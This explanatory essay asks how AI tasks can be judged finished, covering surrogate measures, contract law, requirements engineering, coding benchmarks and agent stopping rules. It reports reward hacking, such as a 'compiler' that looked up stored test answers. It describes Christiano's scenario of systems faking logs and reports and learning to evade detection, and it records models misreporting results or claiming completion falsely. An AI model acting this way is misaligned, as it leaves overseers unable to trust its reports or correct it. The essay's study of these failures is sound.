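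Drexler's reply assumes that developers optimize for time and resources too. In the worked example, Bostrom assigns no penalty to a check and Drexler assigns some, and each is right about the system he describes. Drexler's assumption fits most commercial work, where somebody pays for the computing and waits for the result. But it can fail for parts of a system. Soares warns that a system with a limited overall goal may contain subprocesses that maximize something else, such as efficient memory use, and these may have no stopping point.

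Training can also teach a system to keep working after it has reached the goal. Suppose developers allow an hour for each task and score only the accuracy of the answer. A system that spends the whole hour checking its answer will do at least as well as one that stops after ten minutes, and often slightly better, so training will favor the system that keeps checking.

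## What if success shows only years later, or never?

Developers can score a system's answer only if somebody can tell, when the work ends, whether the answer is good, and often nobody can. A task may have a clear end and an agreed test of success, but the result of that test comes too late to be useful or never comes.

A trial that tests whether a drug prolongs life has to follow patients until enough of them have died, and a company may need five years to learn whether entering a new market was wise.

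Other outcomes are easy to see, but nobody can say what caused them. If profits double after a new chief executive arrives, the reason may be her strategy, a product her predecessor ordered or the collapse of a competitor. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman mention Steve Jobs, who succeeded at Apple but not at NeXT. They add that even in hindsight it may be unclear whether an executive succeeded, as with Jack Welch, who ran General Electric.

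Other outcomes are never observed. A burglar who sees a guard and walks on leaves no trace. If a consultant advises against a merger and the client merges anyway, no one will find out how the client would have done alone.

Waiting can reveal a delayed outcome, but not what caused it. To find the cause, researchers compare many similar cases with and without the treatment, which they can't do for Apple because there is only one. Comparisons can sometimes also reveal successes that nobody observes. Burglary rates in guarded and unguarded buildings might show that guards deter thieves on average, but not whether a particular guard deterred anyone on a given night.

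Delay alone is a serious obstacle to training AI. A system trained only on results that take nine years to appear would get no feedback on its first decision for nine years.

### Proxy measures

The usual remedy is to measure a proxy, something observable now that stands in for the outcome people care about. Cancer researchers use tumor size as a proxy for survival, and schools use test scores as a proxy for how pupils will do later. Medical statisticians call such a proxy a surrogate.

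A good surrogate has to do more than correlate with the outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice gave a stricter condition, which Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, write as

$$W \perp Y \mid S, X$$

Here $W$ indicates who received the treatment, $Y$ is the long-term outcome, $S$ is the surrogate, and $X$ is what researchers knew about each person beforehand. The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of". Among people with the same background and surrogate value, knowing who received the treatment must give no further information about the outcome.

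Suppose a school cuts its class sizes and uses test scores as a surrogate for adult earnings. Prentice's condition fails if small classes also teach children to get along with others, because that raises earnings without raising scores. It can also fail if something unmeasured, such as ambition, raises both scores and earnings. Pupils whose scores rose because of smaller classes may then earn less than ambitious pupils who got the same scores in larger classes.

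Several surrogates together are more likely to capture all the ways in which a treatment works. Athey and colleagues combine them into a surrogate index, which is the expected long-term outcome given the short-term ones:

$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S = s, X = x]$$

Researchers estimate this formula from older records of people whose long-term outcomes they already know. They then use it to predict an outcome for everyone in a new experiment. The estimated effect is the treated group's average prediction minus the untreated group's. Suppose that in the older records each extra point in mathematics goes with a 1 percentage point higher chance of finishing school, and each extra point in reading with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance. If smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, the estimated effect on the chance of finishing school is $4 \times 1 +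 2 \times 0.5 = 5$ percentage points.

The estimate is correct under three assumptions. The treated and untreated groups must be similar at the start, which random assignment ensures. Prentice's condition must hold. And the relationship between the surrogates and the outcome must be the same in the older records as in the experiment, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. In their example, an advertiser uses clicks as a surrogate for sales. If its older records come from informative advertisements, clicks will predict purchases fairly well. But a formula based on those records will badly overrate a clickbait advertisement, which attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product.

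### Nine years of job-training results

Athey and colleagues tried the index on GAIN, a job assistance program that California ran for welfare recipients in the 1980s. In Riverside, researchers had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the program and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next 36 quarters, or nine years, the program raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

Athey and colleagues set aside the later Riverside results to see whether they could have found this sooner. They estimated the index from data on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, then applied it to the early employment, earnings and welfare records from Riverside. For comparison, they calculated a naive estimate, which assumes the average effect so far will continue.

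| Quarters of Riverside data used | Naive estimate (percentage points) | Surrogate index (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |
| Measured effect over 36 quarters | 6.4 | 6.4 |

The naive estimate stays too high for years because the program's effect was large at first and then faded. With six quarters of data, the index was also close for earnings, at $239 a quarter compared with a measured effect of $249. The naive estimate was $327.

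This result is impressive, but it slightly overstates how well the method works. The long-term outcome is an average over all 36 quarters, so the first six count both as surrogates and as part of the outcome. Athey and colleagues also knew the nine-year answer when they judged that six quarters were enough. Someone using the index to predict an unknown outcome would have had to choose the number of quarters without knowing that answer, and one quarter of data would have given an estimate of 1.1.

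Because the long-term data existed, Athey and colleagues could test their assumptions. Prentice's condition held up well for employment with six quarters of surrogates. Among people with the same background and early results, those in the program had an employment rate only 0.4 points higher, which could easily be chance. The comparability assumption failed, because Riverside residents had employment rates about 1.1 points lower than people elsewhere with the same background and early results, a gap too large to put down to chance. The estimate still held up, probably because a gap that is the same for everyone cancels out when researchers subtract the control group's employment rate from the treated group's.

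The result depends mostly on the assumptions. If researchers drop Prentice's condition but keep comparability, six quarters of data are consistent with any effect on employment from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4. If they drop comparability instead, the range runs from a fall of 7.6 points to a rise of 19.4. In both cases, they can't tell whether the program helped or harmed people. Athey and colleagues also prove that nobody can test the assumptions from the short-term experiment and the older records alone, so somebody has to wait for the long-term results at least once. They propose a public library of surrogates that have matched long-term results in several studies, so that later researchers don't have to wait again.

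Other work supports using more than one measure. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) used the GAIN data again and found that estimates came closer to the true effect with more quarters of data, and when earnings and welfare use were added to employment as proxies. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared an index with 18-month revenue at a business. After the first month, the index gave estimates of the treatment's effect indistinguishable from those based on the full 18 months. But choosing whom to target using only revenue from the first one to six months did not produce detectably better results than the company's existing practice.

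### When the proxy improves and patients die

Patients who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors had a plausible explanation, which *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* quotes from the philosopher Jeremy Howick. An extra beat comes before the heart has filled, so the heart pumps too little blood, and such beats can turn into a fatal loss of rhythm. Drugs that suppressed the extra beats therefore seemed likely to save lives.

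The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in the late 1980s. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), doctors first tried three drugs on 2,309 patients and, for 1,727 of them, found one that suppressed the extra beats. Only those patients, in whom treatment was known to improve the proxy, entered the main trial and received either an active drug or a placebo.

After an average of ten months, two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had made survival worse. Of the 730 patients taking them, 56 had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking matching placebos. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3 percent) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5 percent).

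Extra beats did predict death, but the drugs also affected survival in a way that a count of beats could not detect, which violates Prentice's condition. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely mechanism. Flecainide slows electrical signals through the heart, and in muscle that is short of blood this can let a signal circle back and set off a dangerous rhythm. If an AI system had chosen the treatment and developers had scored it on the patients' heart monitor readings, it would have scored highly for prescribing drugs that increased deaths.

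It can be as hard to generalize from a surrogate's failure as from its success. Karakasis and colleagues argue that doctors have applied CAST's results too widely, since most of its patients had had a heart attack within the previous 30 days and few had normal heart function. They find more encouraging results for flecainide in some patients with stable heart disease, but consider that evidence too weak to change practice.

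### Judging the work instead of the result

When the result is unavailable, people can judge how well somebody did the work, as contract law has long allowed. In its principles for international contracts, UNIDROIT (2016), an intergovernmental body that works to harmonize private law, distinguishes a duty to achieve a specific result from a duty of best efforts. Under article 5.1.4, someone who owes best efforts must do what "a reasonable person of the same kind in the same circumstances" would do.

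UNIDROIT's official commentary (2004) compares two distributors. One promises to sell 15,000 items in a year and clearly fails when it sells only 13,000. The other promises its best efforts to expand sales. It must advertise, visit customers and provide proper service as a reasonable distributor would, but if it does, it has kept its promise even if it sells very little. One contract can include both kinds of duty. For example, a firm repairing a machine may owe best efforts on the repair as a whole and a definite result on replacing certain parts.

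Article 5.1.5 lists factors for deciding which duty a contract imposes: its wording, its price and other terms, how risky it normally is to pursue the result, and how far the other party can influence that result. In examples that UNIDROIT kept in its 2016 edition, a space agency whose past launches failed 22 percent of the time does not guarantee that a satellite will reach orbit. A company teaching a client's engineers a new chemical process can't promise that they will master it, because that depends partly on whether they turn up and pay attention. In the last example, the result is easy to see but hard to attribute because both parties contribute to it, so each is responsible under the contract for its own part.

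AI developers have a similar choice. They can run the code a system has written and score what happens, which is outcome-based feedback, or they can have reviewers score the code, or the reasoning behind it, by whether they expect it to work, which is process-based feedback. Reviewers can do this on the day the work is finished, even if the outcome is years away or will never be visible. The system also can't raise its score by interfering with later measurements, because the score doesn't depend on them.

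The disadvantage is that reviewers can reward only what they recognize as good. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, points out that running an engineer's code is a very useful way to evaluate it, and becomes more useful as the engineer gets better and their decisions become harder for the reviewer to judge. UNIDROIT's standard has the same problem, since there may be no "reasonable person of the same kind" to compare with a system that works in ways no person would. Reviewers can also share a mistake. Before CAST, a careful doctor who suppressed a patient's extra heartbeats could have passed a best-efforts test.

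Since 2025, researchers have also used rubrics to train language models on tasks without an automatic test. A rubric lists what a good answer should contain, and another model grades answers against it. For a medical question, the rubric might include asking about other medicines and recommending urgent care for certain symptoms. This allows quick scoring of work with no single right answer, but the rubric is still a proxy. A model can learn to mention everything on the list without giving advice that would make a patient healthier.

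### Can short-term AI compete?

Drexler hopes to make open-ended systems unnecessary, which depends on AI being able to do well without pursuing distant outcomes. Barak and Edelman argue that it can. In their essay, written around the time of GPT-3, they call a goal short-term if it leads to a product that "can stand and be evaluated on its own merits", such as software or a bridge design. A bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers can test its stability before anyone builds it. A strategy for a company or a country is long-term because nobody can assess it with confidence until it has been carried out.

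Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other has AI in every role. They accept that AI will far surpass people at engineering, but both firms have AI engineers. The all-AI firm therefore wins only if an AI chief executive is much better at strategy than a person with AI advice.

Barak and Edelman doubt that greater intelligence would be a large advantage over long periods, because the world is chaotic. Elaborate weather models are much better than simple ones at forecasting a few days ahead, but their advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer, until the best model does no better than a rule of thumb. Barak and Edelman expect business strategy to be similar. They also cite Swedish army entrance tests, on which the heads of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about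 1.2. They argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent. The test scores are weak evidence, because companies also choose leaders for their contacts, confidence and experience, which would lower the average score even if greater intelligence were a large advantage.

Their stronger argument is that quickly checked goals give a system far more to learn from during training. Suppose a system is rewarded only at the end of a series of actions, and each action has a 1 percent chance of leading to a dead end. It will reach the end of 100 actions about 37 percent of the time, but the end of 1,000 actions only about once in 23,000 attempts. Developers have since used reinforcement learning widely to train language models on programming and mathematics, where tests are quick.

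Barak and Edelman want the human-led firm's AI advisers to explain how each decision would improve a measure that people understand, as in "let's sell this product at a loss so we can increase our market share". Market share is a surrogate for long-term success, so the human-led firm depends on surrogates that capture most of what makes a strategy work. An AI chief executive might instead follow a plan that has no short explanation and pays off only if the firm trusts it to the end. In a later discussion of the essay, Barak suggested calling a strategy purely long-term if no combination of short-term measures could explain it. The human-led firm would miss such strategies, so which firm did better would depend on how often they turned out to be valuable.

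Barak and Edelman also doubt that training on short tasks would produce long-term goals by accident. They imagine a system that writes software and the tests for its future work. It could write a faulty test that lowers its score now but raises its scores later. But if developers train it to do as well as possible on each task separately, the training gives it no incentive to do this.

### Christiano's reply

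Christiano replied that developers may not be able to keep judging each task separately. Suppose a business uses AI to write its software and scores the system on how well the software seems to run. Training then favors good code, but it also favors code that hides evidence of problems, alters logs or fakes user reports. The system doesn't need a long-term plan to do this, because a false report can raise its score the same day.

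Weeks later the business may discover the deception, perhaps by talking to users directly or noticing that customers have stopped coming back. The obvious response is to label the incident as bad behavior and add it to the training data. This lengthens the horizon, the period over which results count in judging the system. A system could score well under the new rule by no longer tampering, or by caring about what the business will find weeks later and tampering only in ways that it still won't have discovered. Repeated corrections could therefore produce a system with long-term goals, even though the business only wanted good code. Christiano's estimate, which he called a wild guess, was about a 40 percent chance of a significant problem of this kind if developers kept using roughly the methods of the time.

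He also described a route that doesn't depend on tampering. A system that happened to acquire a long-term goal during training would have reason to score well on every short task, so that training wouldn't change its goal. Edelman found this plausible but speculative, and argued that it would have to happen extremely consistently to show that only systems with long-term goals can be powerful. Christiano agreed that occasional cases would be much less serious, but doubted that developers could reliably tell such systems apart from ones that simply try to score well.

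Edelman's main answer to the tampering argument was that it assumes businesses would ignore the danger Christiano described. He compared a deceptive AI system to a dishonest employee or shoddy accounting, which companies already spend money to prevent because they hurt the company. He also asked why AI would be so good at hiding its deception that people wouldn't notice the pattern.

The comparison with accounting is a fair reason to expect businesses to look for tampering, but Christiano's story already begins with a business that finds tampering and tries to correct it. The correction may teach the system to avoid discovery. Leaving the incidents out of the training data wouldn't entirely remove this danger. Christiano imagined that 5 percent of systems have long-term goals and the other 95 percent tamper whenever doing so benefits them in the short term. A business that stopped using every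 system it caught would still be left with the 5 percent that have long-term goals.

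## How do engineers define when work is done?

Engineers hand over products long before anyone knows all the consequences, so they need a test they can apply on the day of delivery. Finding such a test is difficult because the client wants a particular result in the world, but the engineers deliver only a machine.

### Requirements and specifications

The software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave an influential account of this problem in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). The machine is the computer system the engineers will build. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* summarizes their definition of the environment as the part of the real world that is relevant to the project.

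A requirement is a condition on the environment, which Zave calls "the only thing" that matters for requirements. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, describes a specification as a more restricted requirement, one that gives programmers enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. A specification can therefore mention only what happens where the machine and the environment meet, such as the signals the machine receives and the switches it controls.

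A specification is sufficient if the requirement follows from it and from facts about the environment:

$$K, S \vdash R$$

Here $S$ is the specification, $K$ is the engineers' knowledge of the environment, $R$ is the requirement, and $\vdash$ means that the right side follows logically from the left. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) call this the Zave–Jackson validation formula in *A reference model for requirements engineering*. $K$ and $S$ must also be consistent with each other, because anything follows from a contradiction.

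Suppose a clinic orders a controller for its vaccine refrigerator.

| | |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The vaccines stay between 2 and 8 °C. |
| Specification | The controller turns the compressor on when the sensor reads 6 °C and off when it reads 4 °C. |
| Assumptions about the environment | The sensor reading falls whenever the compressor runs and rises whenever it stops. The vaccines are always within 2 degrees of the reading. |

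The specification and the first assumption keep the reading between 4 and 6 °C. The second assumption then puts the vaccines between 2 and 8 °C, as the clinic wanted.

The engineers test the controller with a range of readings, and it works the switch correctly each time. A nurse then stacks the boxes against the cooling plate at the back, where it is 5 degrees colder than at the sensor. The vaccines are then between −1 and 1 °C, and some freeze and spoil. The controller still meets its specification. More tests of the controller would not have revealed the problem, because the false assumption was about where people put boxes.

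The clinic can make the assumption true by fitting a rack that keeps boxes away from the plate, or the engineers can change the specification to include a second sensor. Both fixes require someone to know how nurses load refrigerators. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering*, a 2025 research review, concludes that checking requirements depends heavily on this kind of knowledge.

An assumption can also become false after delivery, for example when a door seal wears out. Building the controller is an achievement goal, but keeping the vaccines cold is a maintenance goal. The controller can keep them cold only while the assumptions hold, so somebody has to keep checking those assumptions for as long as the clinic stores vaccines.

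### Making vague aims testable

Clients seldom begin with anything as definite as a temperature range. The owner of an online shop may just say that the site should be fast. Suzanne and James Robertson, who developed a widely used template for writing requirements, attach a fit criterion to each requirement, which is a measurement that shows whether a product meets it. For the shop, it might be:

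> Each week, the main content of a product page appears within 2.5 seconds on at least 95 percent of visits from mobile phones.

The owner and the programmers can now agree on whether the site passes, but the criterion leaves out much of what the owner meant. It doesn't cover the search box, the checkout or visits from laptops, and it sets no limit on the slowest 5 percent of visits. If the shop has 100,000 visits from phones in a week, 5,000 of them could take three minutes each and the site would still pass. Those slow visits may all come from villages with poor reception.

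The result also depends on how the shop collects the data. Suppose 6,000 of the 100,000 visits are slow, so only 94 percent meet the limit and the site fails. If customers abandon 2,000 of those slow visits before the page appears, and the software records only pages that finish loading, it records 98,000 visits, of which 94,000 were fast. That is 95.9 percent, so the site passes because the abandoned visits were not counted.

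The programmers could also pass by removing the photographs that customers use to choose products. John Mylopoulos, Lawrence Chung and Brian Nixon published a framework in 1992 that helps designers keep track of such side effects. It deals with soft goals, such as speed, security and ease of use, which have no sharp line between success and failure. They borrowed Herbert Simon's word "satisfice" for meeting such a goal well enough.

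A designer using the framework draws a graph of the goals and the design choices that help or hurt them. For example, smaller photographs help speed but hurt appearance. Storing ready-made copies of pages also helps speed, but customers may see outdated prices. The designer then works through the graph and labels each goal as satisficed, denied, conflicting or undetermined. When some choices strongly help a goal and others strongly hurt it, a person has to decide whether the result is acceptable.

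The graph records why the team shrank the photographs, but it has no number the owner can cite when refusing a slow site. A fit criterion supplies that number without the reasons, so a team can use both. It can also add a criterion for each soft goal that the first one threatens, such as a minimum size for photographs, though this won't cover threats that nobody has thought of.

### Finished increments of an unfinished product

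Software teams usually apply such tests to one small piece of work at a time. Acceptance criteria are the conditions a piece must meet before the client accepts it. If the shop wants to sell gift cards, the criteria might require that a customer can split a payment between a gift card and a bank card, and that the site refuses an expired gift card.

Scrum, a popular method for organizing software teams, adds a general standard called the Definition of Done. Ken Schwaber and Jeff Sutherland's *Scrum Guide* (2020) describes it as the quality that every increment, or usable addition to the product, must reach. It might require that a second programmer has reviewed the code, all tests pass and the help pages are up to date. The gift cards must meet this standard as well as their own acceptance criteria.

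A Scrum team works in sprints, which last a month at most. Each sprint ends on its planned date, even if a feature such as gift cards is not ready. The team does not release the unfinished feature and puts it back on the list of possible work. Scrum thus keeps the success criterion for a feature separate from the termination condition for the sprint.

A team can finish every increment without ever finishing the product, because the list of possible work, called the product backlog, changes as people use what the team has built. Once the shop sells gift cards, customers ask to send them by email, and fraudsters start guessing the card numbers. Each of these can lead to a finite piece of work with its own acceptance criteria. But the Definition of Done applies only to increments, so the owner has to decide separately when to stop ordering them, such as when they reach a larger goal, run out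 of money or close the shop.

### When AI passes the tests

Developers now give AI agents much of this work and often use automated tests to decide whether the agents have finished. The well-known benchmark SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source projects and grades each solution by running tests. The projects themselves use a different standard, in which a programmer submits a change as a pull request and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it.

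To compare the two standards, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests, 265 of which had passed the automated tests. The pull requests came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted about 68 percent of them. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

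METR used that 68 percent to adjust for inconsistency among reviewers. For example, if maintainers would merge a model's solutions to 34 percent of the problems, its adjusted score is $34/68 = 50$ percent. The models scored about 35 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader before this adjustment, and about 24 points lower after it. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the solutions that had passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

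Some of the rejected changes had poor style or didn't follow the project's conventions, which tests of behavior do not measure. Others broke different parts of the program or failed to solve the original problem, and the tests missed it. The mix of reasons for rejection changed as models improved. The number of acceptable solutions barely rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, but many more of Claude 4 Opus's failures were only a matter of code quality.

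The maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes, so "good enough to merge" isn't a sharp standard either. On average, they rated the human-written changes about 90 percent of the way to acceptable, so much of the disagreement was over finishing touches. When METR counted any test-passing change rated at least 80 percent of the way there as a success, the models' adjusted scores were still about half their scores from the automated grader.

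METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. They had one attempt at each problem, while a human programmer would usually revise a change after a maintainer's comments. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. On the other hand, the human-written solutions changed only about 17 lines on average. The average was over 500 in an earlier comparison of 18 tasks, where METR's own staff reviewed one model's work.

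Tests can also be too strict. The AI company OpenAI points out that the tests in a pull request often check one specific change, so they can reject a different solution that works as well. METR found little of this in its sample. Maintainers reviewed 31 solutions that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found valid solutions to only one problem.

### Visible and hidden tests

A longer program gives an agent more ways to pass the tests without meeting the specification. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 30 programming tasks. They ranged from a small program that reads a data format, about 1,500 lines in the paper's own version, to the core of an operating system, at about 110,000 lines. Each agent received a written specification and visible tests, which it could run as often as its step budget allowed. *SpecBench* then ran a second set of tests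 that the agent had never seen.

The visible tests check features one at a time, while the hidden tests check them in combination. For a database, the visible tests check separately that a user can join two tables, group the results and filter the groups. A hidden test does all three in a single query. The specification requires these combinations, and Zhao and colleagues' own version of each program passes both sets of tests.

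Their measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

An agent that passes all 59 visible tests but only 62 of 93 hidden ones scores 100 percent and 67 percent respectively, a gap of 33 points. In the experiments, nearly all the agents scored close to 100 percent on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among tasks over 25,000 lines, where an agent passed every visible test and no hidden ones.

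The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in program size. But size was only a rough guide to the gap ($R^2$ = 0.21, where 1 is a perfect fit). More capable models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest model had one. Letting agents work longer did not reliably help, since they could use the extra steps to patch single features without making the features work together.

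Zhao and colleagues call the gap "reward hacking", meaning raising a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. The term clearly fits some cases, such as an agent that wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up stored answers to the visible tests instead of translating programs. But an agent that honestly tries to build a database and gets the combined queries wrong produces the same kind of gap. The gap therefore measures how far the visible tests overstate a program's quality, and is only weak evidence of whether the agent was trying to cheat. In either case, the overstatement is the main problem for a client deciding whether to accept the program, and keeping some tests back is a practical way to detect it.

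SpecBench compares tests with a specification that everyone can read. In METR's study, the maintainers also cared about things missing from the problem description. The refrigerator fails even though the tests match the specification and the specification matches what the clinic asked for. A client who relies on passing tests is exposed to all of these errors.

### Grading real work by hand

Epoch AI, a research group, has tried to avoid the weaknesses of automatic tests by having models do its staff's work and grading the results by hand. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, building interactive data tools and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human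 help.

The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the standards on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean Epoch could hand over 65 percent of the work. A manager would have rejected or sent back every task, and the missing 35 percent may contain the hardest parts. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Someone using a checklist could confirm that the experiment ran and that the report had a finding, but they would have had to understand the experiment to see that the finding was wrong.

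In November, Hong (2026) reported results for six models, including newer ones, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard for an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are roughly equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when analyzing a data center, so whether that work was acceptable depended on whom Epoch would otherwise have hired. Models also preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests that agents may be poor judges of whether they have finished.

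The result "none on any task" comes from a set of tasks that is harder than Epoch's work as a whole, because Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task before the October results. Epoch removed it because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

AI is also becoming able to meet clients' standards in more kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, at least as well as a paid professional, as judged by people. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects when the index began, and that Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8 percent.

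### Tasks without a written specification

Nobody had written down everything the maintainers or Epoch's staff wanted. Drexler doesn't think a task needs a formal specification, as his translation example illustrates. His claim about automating biomedical research rests on a similar point. A laboratory can ask for a compound that blocks a particular protein without first settling what makes a human life go well.

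Drexler suggests several ways for a system to learn what people want. It can observe people doing a job to learn both what they are trying to achieve and how they do it. Developers can also train models to predict what people approve and disapprove of. If such a model predicts that people would care about a choice but can't predict whether they would approve, the system can ask them. When many people use the same service, one person's correction can improve it for the others.

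A formal specification can also be a product of the work. In Drexler's scheme for engineering design, one component turns the client's conversation and sketches into an informal description. Another turns this description into technical specifications and revises them as the client's aims become clearer. The system then generates designs, simulates them and scores them, including against constraints that nobody has stated. For example, a clinic reviewing a simulated refrigerator might notice that the design doesn't match how its nurses load one.

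This approach helps most when people can recognize a good result more easily than they can define one, and when they have plenty of examples to learn from. Translation meets both conditions, and a reader can usually correct a clumsy sentence easily. The approach is poorly suited to the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear power plant, because real emergencies are rare and the first mistake could be a disaster. Examples can also all reflect the same false assumption. A refrigerator controller trained only on records from clinics that keep boxes at the front would learn nothing about the cooling plate at the back.

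Examples weren't enough in one of Epoch's tests. Fable 5.1 received many samples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, while a human designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. But Epoch allowed only one attempt, without help, and METR's models couldn't respond to the maintainers' comments. Drexler's proposal relies on feedback as well as examples, and neither study tested how well the models would have done with feedback.

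## How do AI agents decide that they have finished?

Tests and reviewers judge an agent's work after it is handed in, so something must first decide that the work is ready. For an agent built on a language model, this decision comes up on every pass through its loop. The program that runs the loop, called the runtime, carries out any tool request in the model's reply and then calls the model again with the result.

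### What ends the loop

Most agent frameworks, the software kits used to build agents, leave the decision to the model. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, surveyed 17 widely used frameworks. In 13 of them, the usual signal to stop is something the model generates. In three, ordinary program code decides, and the documentation of the last one doesn't explain how a run normally ends. Wang and colleagues did not choose the frameworks at random, so their survey shows that the practice is common but can't be used to estimate the share of all frameworks that follow it.

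| Signal | What the runtime looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No tool request | A reply that doesn't ask for a tool | OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK |
| Finish tool | A call to a tool that exists only to end the run | smolagents |
| Written marker | An agreed phrase in the model's text | CAMEL |
| Program state | A stopping event that the developer has defined | LlamaIndex Workflows |
| Limit | A count of turns that has reached its maximum | Semantic Kernel, 5 by default |

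The most common signal that an agent has finished is a reply without a tool request. This is easy to detect, but a model also replies this way when it asks the user a question or says what it will do next. The coding agent OpenHands records any such reply as "finished", although it has a separate status, "stuck", for runs that can't proceed.

Many runtimes add a limit in case the agent doesn't stop on its own. Home Assistant, a home-automation program, allows 10 rounds of tool use, and OpenHands allows 500. Reaching the limit ends the run without showing whether the task is done, as with truncation in Gymnasium.

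### Can a model report its own progress?

A model that decides when to stop needs to track its progress. Wang and colleagues tested this ability on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps simulated customers with problems such as a slow phone connection. They added an instruction to end every message to the customer with a tag naming the stage of the task: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. They determined the correct tag independently, by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the simulation and reading its state.

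Of the 11 models that ran the full set of telecom tasks, four mostly ignored the instruction and tagged about a tenth of their messages at best. The others reported well at some stages and badly at others. These are the percentages of correct reports for four OpenAI models, in order of release:

| Model | Before acting | Partly done | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6 | 5.8 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4 | 11.5 | 87.3 |
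| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5 | 42.3 | 67.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6 | 100.0 | 48.1 |

(GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra often wrapped their replies in a format that the grading program rejected, so their figures count the tags inside the wrapper.)

The older models' reports usually lagged behind the work. Among the five models that did worst partway through, 82 to 90 percent of the readable wrong tags were for a stage the task had already left. In the rest, the models reported completion too soon.

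GPT-6 Astra's mistakes came at the end of tasks, when it kept reporting that work remained. Except in tasks that end with a transfer to a human, it never reported completion before the customer had said something like "it works now". This may be sensible, since a technician might also wait for the customer to confirm the fix before closing a job. But a runtime that relied on the report would keep the agent running after the simulation showed that the problem was solved.

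An agent's report of completion can also change when the task hasn't. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues used scripted tasks with two steps, such as moving a meeting and then telling the participants. After the first step, they removed the tool needed for the second and stated that another system would handle that step. False reports of completion rose from 6.2 to 64.4 percent across nine models. Some models may have taken "completed" to mean that nothing was left for them to do. That reading is reasonable, but a runtime that used the report to check whether the participants had been told would get the wrong answer.

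Asking again doesn't help much. When Wang and colleagues directly questioned models that had wrongly reported completion, all 820 answers repeated the mistake.

### Stopping too early

An agent can stop before its task is complete or keep working after it is. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) call these failures premature termination and termination miss, and add a third, the step loop, in which an agent repeats earlier steps for no reason. They planted such failures in successful runs to test a diagnostic tool, so their data doesn't show how often these failures occur naturally.

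In one τ²-bench run, a customer needed a connection of at least 200 megabits per second. The model measured 27.5, then called the "done" tool, which ended the run. The run used a version of the benchmark without a simulated customer. On that version, GPT-4.1 scored zero on 63 of 114 tasks, and GPT-5.5 scored zero on 30. Those zeros include runs in which the model did the wrong work as well as runs it ended too soon.

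Wang and colleagues separated some of these causes in a further experiment, in which eight models attempted 12 two-step tasks six times each. One runtime required stage markers and ended the run if a marker was missing or indicated that the task was complete. The models finished 40.8 percent of the tasks. They falsely claimed completion in only 1.6 percent of runs, but the runtime ended 22.7 percent of runs because a marker was missing.

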